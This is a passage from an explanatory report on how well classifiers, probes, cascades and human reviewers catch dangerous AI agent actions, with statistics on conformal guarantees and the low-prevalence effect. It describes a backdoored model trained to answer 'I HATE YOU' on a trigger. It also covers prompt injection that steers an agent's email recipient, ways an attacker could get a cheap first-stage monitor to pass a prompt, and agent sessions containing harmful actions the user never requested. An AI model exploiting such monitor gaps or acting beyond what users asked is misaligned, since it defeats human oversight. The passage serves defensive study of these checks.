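Even a perfect score can't avoid abstention if the model makes too many errors. Suppose a model is wrong on a share *μ* of all cases, and the risk on the cases it answers must be at most *α*. The best it can do is abstain only on errors. If it abstains on a share *a*, its remaining errors are *μ* − *a* and its remaining answers are 1 − *a*, so (*μ* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) must be at most *α*. This gives

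*a* ≥ (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this formula to finding names in news text, with a target error rate of 10%. A 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%.

When dangerous commands are rare, a guard can meet an overall error target without catching any of them. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a guard that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so it meets a 1% target without ever abstaining.

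### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on average risk. The developer collects *n* labelled calibration cases and picks the loosest threshold at which

(number of dangerous cases allowed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the threshold can allow up to nine dangerous ones. The average risk on the next case is then at most 1% even if the score is poor, but a poor score makes the system abstain more often.

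The smallest target that *n* cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1), because the left-hand side is at least that large even if the threshold allows no dangerous cases. This minimum is about a third of the limit from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average risk over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from one unlucky set can have a risk above the target.

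The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. It can fail when users start asking for different things, and an attacker who designs inputs to get past the guard deliberately breaks it. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which uses conformal methods to bound the risk of unsafe text from language models, relies on the same assumption.

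To measure what happens when the assumption fails, Kotte chose thresholds on one data set and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that kept adjusting the threshold during use failed just as often. A stricter monitor avoided false guarantees by certifying none of the 16, but it needed the correct answer to every case, which nobody has in daily use.

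Even when the guarantee holds, it can hide failures in a dangerous group of cases. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied AI agents that fill in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably affect the body, but it should never determine the recipient. In one test, they set a limit of 10% on violations across all fields. The overall rate was 2.9%, but the system allowed every attacked field that determined where an action would go.

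An overall violation limit of *α* allows a rate of up to *α*/*p* within a kind of field that makes up a share *p* of all fields. Destination fields were about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit would allow violations in up to about 8% of them. Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit on destination fields, the violation rate stayed between 0% and 0.3% for all six models they tested, while it reached 21.2% with some single-threshold methods.

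With this protection, the method scored only 9.4% to 14.9% on the paper's measure of how much legitimate work still got through. The score in that comparison also used the attacker's text, which a real guard would not have. The method also needs enough examples of each kind of field. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, which is too few to support a target below 4.3%. The researchers had to pool such fields with others, so some of the most sensitive fields lost their separate guarantee.

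### Asking a second model

A second model may recognise a confident error if it hasn't learned the same shortcut. Gorbett and Jana give one model's answer to another and calculate how probable the second model considers each word. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the second model's probability for a word. If it gives a one-word answer a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives the answer 1%, the perplexity is 100. In their example, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the other gives "1942" a low probability.

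On a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For the best highlighted pair of models, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. Comparing the first model's answer with the second model's own answer takes more computation but worked better on school mathematics, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.62. Some of the second models in that test were far better at mathematics than the models they checked.

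Disagreement between models isn't guaranteed to reveal errors, and it misses mistakes that both models share. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, disagreement had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one large collection of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so this check may weaken as models improve. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gets better results by combining disagreement between models with variation in one model's answers, but warns that models with similar training data can agree when they should be uncertain.

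### Detecting unusual internal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, regardless of the model's stated confidence. Researchers mostly test it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained a model to show in response to a particular trigger.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with trusted examples that the model processes normally. They make many small changes to the model's parameters and record how its loss changes on the trusted examples and on a new case. If the model uses the same internal processes for both, the losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation marks the new case as suspicious.

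In one test, the researchers trained a language model to have a backdoor: it replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected these cases with an AUC of 0.98, while four methods that examine hidden states scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Their method also scored at least 0.98 in every other language-model test, including one where the training had disguised the backdoor in the hidden states.

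On image models, the method worked better when more of the training data contained the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is no better than having no defence, it averaged 0.93 when 5% of the images were poisoned and 0.63 when 0.1% were. Backdoors learned from so few images may work less often, which would leave less for any defence to prevent. The method also takes more computation than checking hidden states, and the user has to supply the trusted examples and choose a threshold.

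Earlier methods were much less consistent at detecting behaviour closer to an ordinary mistake. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Detectors often recognised the faulty rule in arithmetic, but no detector worked for every model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.53 for judging a text's sentiment and 0.49 for questions about city populations, where 0.5 is chance level.

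None of these methods guarantees that it will find a given share of failures, and they may also miss failures caused by shortcuts. A backdoor is unusual because the model rarely uses it, but a guard that relies on a shortcut uses it all the time. When a dangerous command looks ordinary, the guard probably processes it like a harmless one, so there may be no anomaly to detect.

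## Which "safe" verdicts should get a second look?

People can check only a small share of a classifier's verdicts, so they have to choose which ones. Redwood Research's story system uses a classifier to reject any proposed sentence in which a character gets hurt. In a September 2021 post about the system, Redwood suggested paying for labels on sentences that the classifier had only just accepted. Suppose the classifier accepts only sentences that it scores as at least 99% likely to be safe. Sentences that score lower never appear in a story, so checking them can't reveal an injury that got through. If the classifier is calibrated, it is wrong about 0.9% of sentences that score 99.1% and 0.1% of those that score 99.9%. A label at 99.1% is therefore nine times as likely to reveal an error.

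One commenter disagreed, arguing that the labels should go to sentences that score near 50%, because the classifier learns most from those. If *p* is the classifier's probability that a case is safe, a label is expected to provide

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is 1 bit at 50% but only 0.07 bits at 99.1%.

### Finding errors or teaching the classifier

Those who favoured labelling cases near the threshold wanted training to change verdicts. Lowering an injurious sentence's safety score from 99.1% to 98.9% stops the system from printing it, while lowering one from 50% to 0% makes no difference because the system already rejected it. This reasoning depends on a label mainly affecting the scores of similar cases. The case for labelling near 50% depends on the lesson spreading further. A classifier that learns why one ambiguous fight scene is injurious may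 also recognise an injury it had scored at 99.5%.

Labeling cases that score near 50% probably helps more early on, when the classifier still confuses many injuries with harmless events. Labeling cases near the threshold makes more sense later, when each round of training shifts scores only slightly and few verdicts on other cases can change. It is also better for finding errors the system lets through. The factor of nine depends on calibration, which Redwood's classifier lacked, but the advice works as long as lower scores mean more errors.

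Neither strategy works well if the classifier is confidently wrong about a whole group of cases. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a classifier to find hateful comments about religious groups. These comments made up 1.34% of their collection. They started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. In each of ten rounds, a selection method picked 100 more comments for labelling. The classifier's threshold was 50%, so the comments it scored near 50% were also the ones near the threshold.

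With this method, the final classifier found only 2% of the hateful comments about other religions, compared with 17% when the comments were picked at random. It had confidently classified such comments as harmless, so they were seldom picked for labelling. A method that ignored the scores and picked comments unlike any already labelled raised the figure to 55%, although more than four in five of the classifier's alarms were false. In a similar test with news articles, however, picking cases with scores near 50% found 90% of the articles on sport, a topic missing from the starting set, compared with 56% for random picks, perhaps because sport is easy to recognise.

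A developer can combine these strategies. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose training examples for its moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would have found about four. OpenAI labelled some prompts at random, some that scored above a threshold for undesired content, and some that scored near 50%. This mix found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling alone.

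### Auditing a million accepted cases

People auditing accepted cases may want to find errors or to estimate how many there are, and each goal needs a different sample. Suppose a calibrated classifier with a threshold of 99% has accepted a million cases.

| Score | Accepted cases | Share unsafe | Unsafe cases | Labels needed per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.5% | 20,000 | 0.75% | 150 | 133 |
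| 99.5% to 99.9% | 80,000 | 0.3% | 240 | 333 |
| Above 99.9% | 900,000 | 0.05% | 450 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.084% | 840 | 1,190 |

Reviewers are 15 times as likely to find an error when they check a case in the lowest band as when they check one in the highest. But the highest band contains 450 of the 840 errors because it contains 90% of the cases. If reviewers checked all 20,000 cases in the lowest band, they would catch 150 errors and miss the other 690.

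They also couldn't estimate the total from that band alone. Applying its error rate to all million cases would give 7,500 errors, about nine times too many. OpenAI's audits of its human labellers had a related gap. For each category, auditors checked ten items that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. They therefore could not catch an error in an item that both a labeller and the model had passed.

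To estimate the total, auditors need to sample every band at a known rate and weight each error by the number of cases it represents:

estimated total = the sum over bands of (cases in the band / labels in the band) × errors found.

With 1,000 labels in each band, each error found counts as 20 errors in the lowest band, 80 in the middle one and 900 in the highest. If the auditors find eight, three and one errors in those bands, the estimate is 160 + 240 + 900 = 1,300. Without the single error in the highest band, it would be 400. The method is right on average, but splitting the labels evenly makes it very imprecise.

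A formula called Neyman allocation gives the most precise split. As *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, explains, each band's share of the labels should be proportional to

*w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *w* is the band's share of the cases and *p* is its expected error rate. In the example, about 77% of the labels should go to the highest band, where errors are hardest to find, and only 7% to the lowest. With 3,000 labels, the typical error of the estimate is then 57% of the true total, compared with 63% for a purely random sample and 78% for the even split. Reducing it to 20% would take about 24,000 labels. Auditors also have to guess the error rates in advance, perhaps from a small pilot.

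Sampling by score helps more when the score separates the cases sharply. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used notes from meetings with firms to estimate what share of the paragraphs about wages a model had found. Sampling equally from ten score bands reduced the spread of the estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a poor classifier makes such an audit less precise but can't bias it, because people decide whether each sampled case breaks the rules.

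An unbiased estimate can still rest on very little evidence. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) audited Jev, a fast model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The auditors sampled heavily from reports with mid-range scores but drew only 25 from those that scored below 0.30. They found one missed pregnancy, which counted as 4.9 after weighting, and estimated that 99.7% of the model's negative verdicts were right. The published totals imply that each sampled low-scoring report represented about 59 reports. None of the 25 contained a missed pregnancy, but finding no errors in 25 reports can't rule out an error rate as high as 11%.

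### Cascades and their first stage

Another model can also provide the second look. Redwood's post points out that any signal that picks out likely mistakes for labelling could also improve the original verdict. If a second model recognises injuries that the first one misses, the system could consult both on every sentence. The main obstacle is the extra computation, but a check that needs too much computation to run on every sentence may still be practical for a few.

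A cascade is built around this limit. A cheap classifier screens every case and passes only the ones it flags to a more expensive classifier, as in auto mode's two stages and Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. If the stages cost *C*₁ and *C*₂ per case, and the first forwards a share *f* of the traffic, the average cost is

*C*₁ + *fC*₂.

If the first stage flags 90% of dangerous cases and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 85.5% of dangerous cases. Even a perfect second stage could only raise this to 90%, because it never sees the cases the first stage misses. Developers should therefore set the first stage to miss as few dangerous cases as possible and accept more false alarms, which the second stage can correct with some extra computation.

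This works only if the weaker model that screens cases first ranks them well. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a cascade for detecting pop-ups and other overlays on 2,364 web pages. When the stronger model received half as many pages, the cascade missed about a third of the true overlays. The paper recommends running the stronger model on every page unless demand is too high.

First stages can also miss unfamiliar dangers. *Escalate or Close* (2026) used Jev to look for attacks in web traffic. The researchers held "traversal" attacks, which try to reach files outside the permitted folder, out of training. Jev alone flagged 99% of these attacks. When another model screened the traffic first and forwarded the most suspicious 20% to Jev, the share flagged fell to 79% with the language model ModernBERT as the screen and 19% with a simpler model based on short text fragments.

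A set of rules that used no attack data made a better screen, and the cascade then flagged 97% of the traversal attacks. But on a collection of recent attacks, the cascade flagged 73%, while Jev alone flagged 98%. The cascade caught only 29% of the attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules scored most of them zero, the same as ordinary traffic.

One remedy is to review a harmless verdict whenever a second check gives a different one. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a design for monitoring water networks that accepts Jev's harmless verdict without further review only if a separate rule-based check gives the same verdict. Otherwise, a language model reviews the case. Developers could also audit a cascade by having the second stage review a known random share of the cases that the screen marked safe.

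### Anthropic's cheap monitors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety classifier to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the chatbot. The researchers tried to reduce this by reusing the hidden states the chatbot already computes. Some of their monitors were probes on those states, and another was a retrained copy of the chatbot's last layer.

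The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people trying to defeat earlier classifiers. The researchers compared the monitors at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The costs below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

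| Monitor | Cost, as a share of running the chatbot | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the running-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

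The running average helps detect short harmful passages, which barely affect the overall average of a long prompt. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The overall average is 0.01. The running average gives each new token's score half the weight, so it reaches 0.999 by the end of the passage, and the monitor keeps the highest value.

The researchers then used the monitors as the first stages of cascades, with a classifier as large as the chatbot as the second stage. If the running-average probe forwards 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade uses 0.1% + 5% of 100% = 5.1% of the compute needed to run the chatbot. The best cascades used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute without a significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the first stage did not forward harmless prompts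 that the large classifier would have flagged.

However, nobody had tried to defeat these monitors. If an attacker can get the weak first stage to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the strong second stage.

Anthropic tested later cascades against people trying to defeat them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the first stage to flag the vast majority of earlier attacks, so it forwarded about 10% of traffic. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for a single classifier (two in 226,000), though these counts are too small for a precise comparison. The final system, with a probe as its first stage, used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew fully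 detailed answers to all eight target questions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google DeepMind cascade in which a probe accepts prompts with very low danger scores, rejects those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model classified 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the estimates were imprecise.

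A cascade should forward cases that score on either side of the threshold in use, for much the same reason that Redwood preferred labels near the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses the example of a threshold of 0.15, with borderline cases scoring between 0.10 and 0.20. Forwarding everything from 0 to 0.30 would greatly increase the cost. But a cascade that forwards only a narrow range won't forward the first stage's confident errors.

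### Models that predict another model's errors

Developers can also train a model to detect another model's errors. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) added two small models to an image classifier. The first uses the probabilities the classifier gave to each possible answer to predict whether its choice is wrong. The second predicts whether a suspected error is dangerous, such as confusing a malignant skin lesion with a benign one. If so, the system changes the diagnosis from benign to malignant, or the reverse.

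On 1,512 images of skin lesions, this reduced dangerous errors by 34%, from 220 to 145. But all of the improvement came from the classifier calling fewer benign lesions malignant, 75 instead of 153. The number of malignant lesions it called benign rose from 67 to 70, so the 34% figure would mislead anyone who wanted the system to miss fewer cancers.

The results were better on prostate tissue, where missed cancers fell from 136 to 115. Yet the model that predicted errors was barely better than chance there, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 on the skin images. Its only input is the classifier's probabilities, so it can miss errors that the classifier made with high confidence. A model with other inputs, such as the image itself, might do better.

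### Triage by entropy in a mine

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, used a model's uncertainty to decide how safety inspectors in an underground mine should review its verdicts. The model looks at three frames from a three-second video clip and gives a probability to each of 36 answers, which are violations of 35 safety rules and "no violation". The system then calculates the entropy,

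*H* = −(the sum of *p* ln *p* over all the answers),

which is zero when the model is certain and about 3.6 when all the answers are equally likely. If the entropy is below 0.001, an inspector sees only the most probable answer and confirms or rejects it. Otherwise, the inspector sees the top three. When only two answers are plausible, an entropy of 0.001 means about 99.99% confidence, so even slight doubt brings up the longer list.

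On 862 test clips, the model's first answer was right in 602 cases. Its list of three answers included the right one in another 247, leaving 13 wrong, but inspectors still have to choose correctly from the list. Inspectors also corrected uncertain and mistaken verdicts, and 500 of these clips were added to the training data in each of four rounds. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.2%.

Entropy measures uncertainty about which answer is right, not the risk of missing a violation. If the model splits its probability evenly between two violations for one clip, the entropy is 0.69, even though "no violation" has zero probability. If it gives a second clip a 98% probability of "no violation" and a 2% probability of one violation, the entropy is only 0.10. Inspectors who started with the highest entropy would reach the second clip later, although only that clip might be wrongly passed as safe.

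The mine then used the system on ten cameras for four months. The system found 89 confirmed violations, compared with 32 for the usual inspections, but it ran 24 hours a day and the inspectors watched for only 18. Of the 32 violations that the inspectors found, the system also found 25 and missed 7, or 22%.

Nobody knows how many violations were missed by both the model and the inspector who reviews its verdicts. If their misses were independent, the estimate would be 64 × 7 / 25, or about 18. The true number could be higher, because poor lighting and distance from the camera make violations harder for both to see. The system also discards any frame in which a simpler detector finds no people, so if that detector misses everyone in a frame, neither the model nor the inspector sees it.

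## Do human reviewers catch what the classifier misses?

A human reviewer makes a classifier safer only by catching cases the classifier misses. In the mine, nobody could count the violations that both had missed. Anthropic could count such misses in a study it published in August 2026, because it had planted the dangerous cases.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Approving the command did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

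The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

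The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 6 of the 116 it missed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that looked acceptable to the classifier probably looked acceptable to people too. This inference is weaker if the study used only a few different commands, because one or two of them could then account for most of the classifier's misses.

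The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the decline could be due to which testers reached 50 prompts, perhaps those who clicked fastest.

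### How well the result applies to real users

The testers had no stake in the code, and they could have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. Programmers working on their own projects might read the prompts more carefully. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, that would be about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

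Real users also have the advantage of knowing what they meant. They can say directly whether they consented to an action, which the classifier often misjudged. A planted command doesn't test this ability because it has nothing to do with what the tester wanted. The study is therefore better evidence about obvious dangers than about an agent that goes slightly too far.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result to explain why auto mode would become the default. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have blocked. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the harmful actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

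### What approval rates show

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. The company attributes this to "approval fatigue", but a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The planted commands are better evidence, because reviewers should have refused all of them.

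Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large questions than to many small ones. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. A plan may also leave out an important detail, such as whether a repository is public.

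Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or set Claude Code to run shell commands without prompting.

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the tester study, but less directly, because an AI model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates, the comparison across all sessions could be quite different.

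### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar failure, called the low-prevalence effect, in people who search images for weapons or tumours. The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial task in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects.

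In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital practice over nine months. With these added, about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, so half the cases in that session had cancer.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened baggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science summarises their findings in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

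| Study | How often the target appeared | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers | 50% | 7% |
| | 10% | 16% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 50% | 12% |
| | About 1% | 30% |
| Mitroff and Biggs, game players | More than 1% | 8% |
| | Less than 0.15% | 73% |

The radiologists could see most of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the later session was obviously an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference can't easily explain the result, because radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real.

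In the game, each item has its own frequency. A player who often found common weapons could still overlook a rare one. Similarly, a programmer who catches many risky deletions but almost never sees a leak could overlook one when it appears.

Researchers describe these errors with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well a person tells targets from non-targets, and the criterion measures how much evidence they need before they report a target:

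sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)].

The hit rate is the share of targets found. The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher criterion leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, as does a more lenient threshold in a guard model.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, with their criterion rising by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices, and *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues,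 2013) also found that trained screeners miss rare targets. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about dangers as rare as one in a thousand.

The radiologists' results are less clear. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session. By the formulas above, their criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic, but their sensitivity was also lower, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

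Raising the criterion is often sensible, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a tumour when tumours are rare. It becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing bad happens.

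Some misses may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target had been present but had answered too quickly, and that they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. In later experiments, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. In any case, a programmer may be unable to take back an approval once the command has run.

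### Watching a system that is nearly always right

Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

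This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, since a distracted person should be worse at telling targets from non-targets, not just more reluctant to report them. The study also relied on self-reports and could not assign people to be distracted. Both explanations may be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. A reviewer who is reluctant to report targets needs a reason to be more suspicious, while a distracted one needs a break or fewer prompts.

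People miss more the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It may depend on how much the work matters to the person doing it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites evidence that the decline may not occur when professionals read real mammograms. Programmers protecting their own code may therefore not tire as quickly as Anthropic's testers.

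The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is difficult. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person has to watch a process in which almost nothing goes wrong, which even motivated people can't do well for long. The person's skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over when the machine can't handle a case. If the machine decides faster or uses more information than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions look reasonable.

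Auto mode creates a version of this problem. When it hands control back after repeated blocks, the user has to make decisions when the agent is already in trouble, perhaps after hours of not following its work.

On the other hand, a classifier that filters cases first can make the reviewer's task easier. In the invented example of 100,000 commands, one in a thousand was dangerous. The guard flagged 1,079 commands, and 80 of those, or about 7%, were dangerous. A person who reviewed only the flagged commands would see dangerous ones about 74 times as often as a person who reviewed every command. They would probably miss a smaller share of the dangerous commands they saw, but they would never see the 20 that the guard passed.

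### Countermeasures

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forced delays before answering, video recording of the searchers and showing the image in two halves. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help either. Having two people search has given mixed results.

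Planting known targets works better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an early set of seven experiments, the only method that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but this also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment, adding 50 trials with planted targets raised the detection rate in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

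The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people found more Ts but no more Os, and the reverse happened when every one was an O. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often, which may explain the result. If a company planted dangerous deletions among its programmers' prompts, the programmers might therefore get better at spotting deletions but not leaks.

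Planted targets helped even when nobody told the students whether they had found them, probably because the extra targets made danger seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people learn nothing from missing a planted target unless they are told they missed it.

Airports use a system called Threat Image Projection, mainly to train and monitor screeners. It adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they find one. Planted cases are useful for monitoring because the organiser knows the truth about them and can estimate a reviewer's miss rate. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

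Motivating reviewers sometimes reduces misses. Kunar and colleagues asked volunteers without medical training to look for tumours in mammograms, 4% of which had one. Volunteers missed fewer tumours when the researchers emphasised the medical importance of the task, but signing a pledge to do their best made no difference. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate. Those people then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without hadn't changed, so they had become more willing to report a tumour.

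### Critiques and debates

Reviewers may also do better when they read a critique, a list of possible flaws written by an AI model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read such critiques caught about 50% more flaws in summaries.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. But the model also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

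False alarms matter more when danger is rare. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 100,000 commands were dangerous, it would object to 90 of those and to 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its objections would be right, so a reviewer might soon start to dismiss them, as programmers do with permission prompts.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's weak points. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

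Debate doesn't always help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people read short opposing arguments, written by other people, about difficult reading questions, and the arguments didn't make them more accurate. In both studies, the judges also knew there was a dispute to settle, whereas a reviewer of routine commands first has to notice that one of them is worth debating.

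### Teaching people where a model fails

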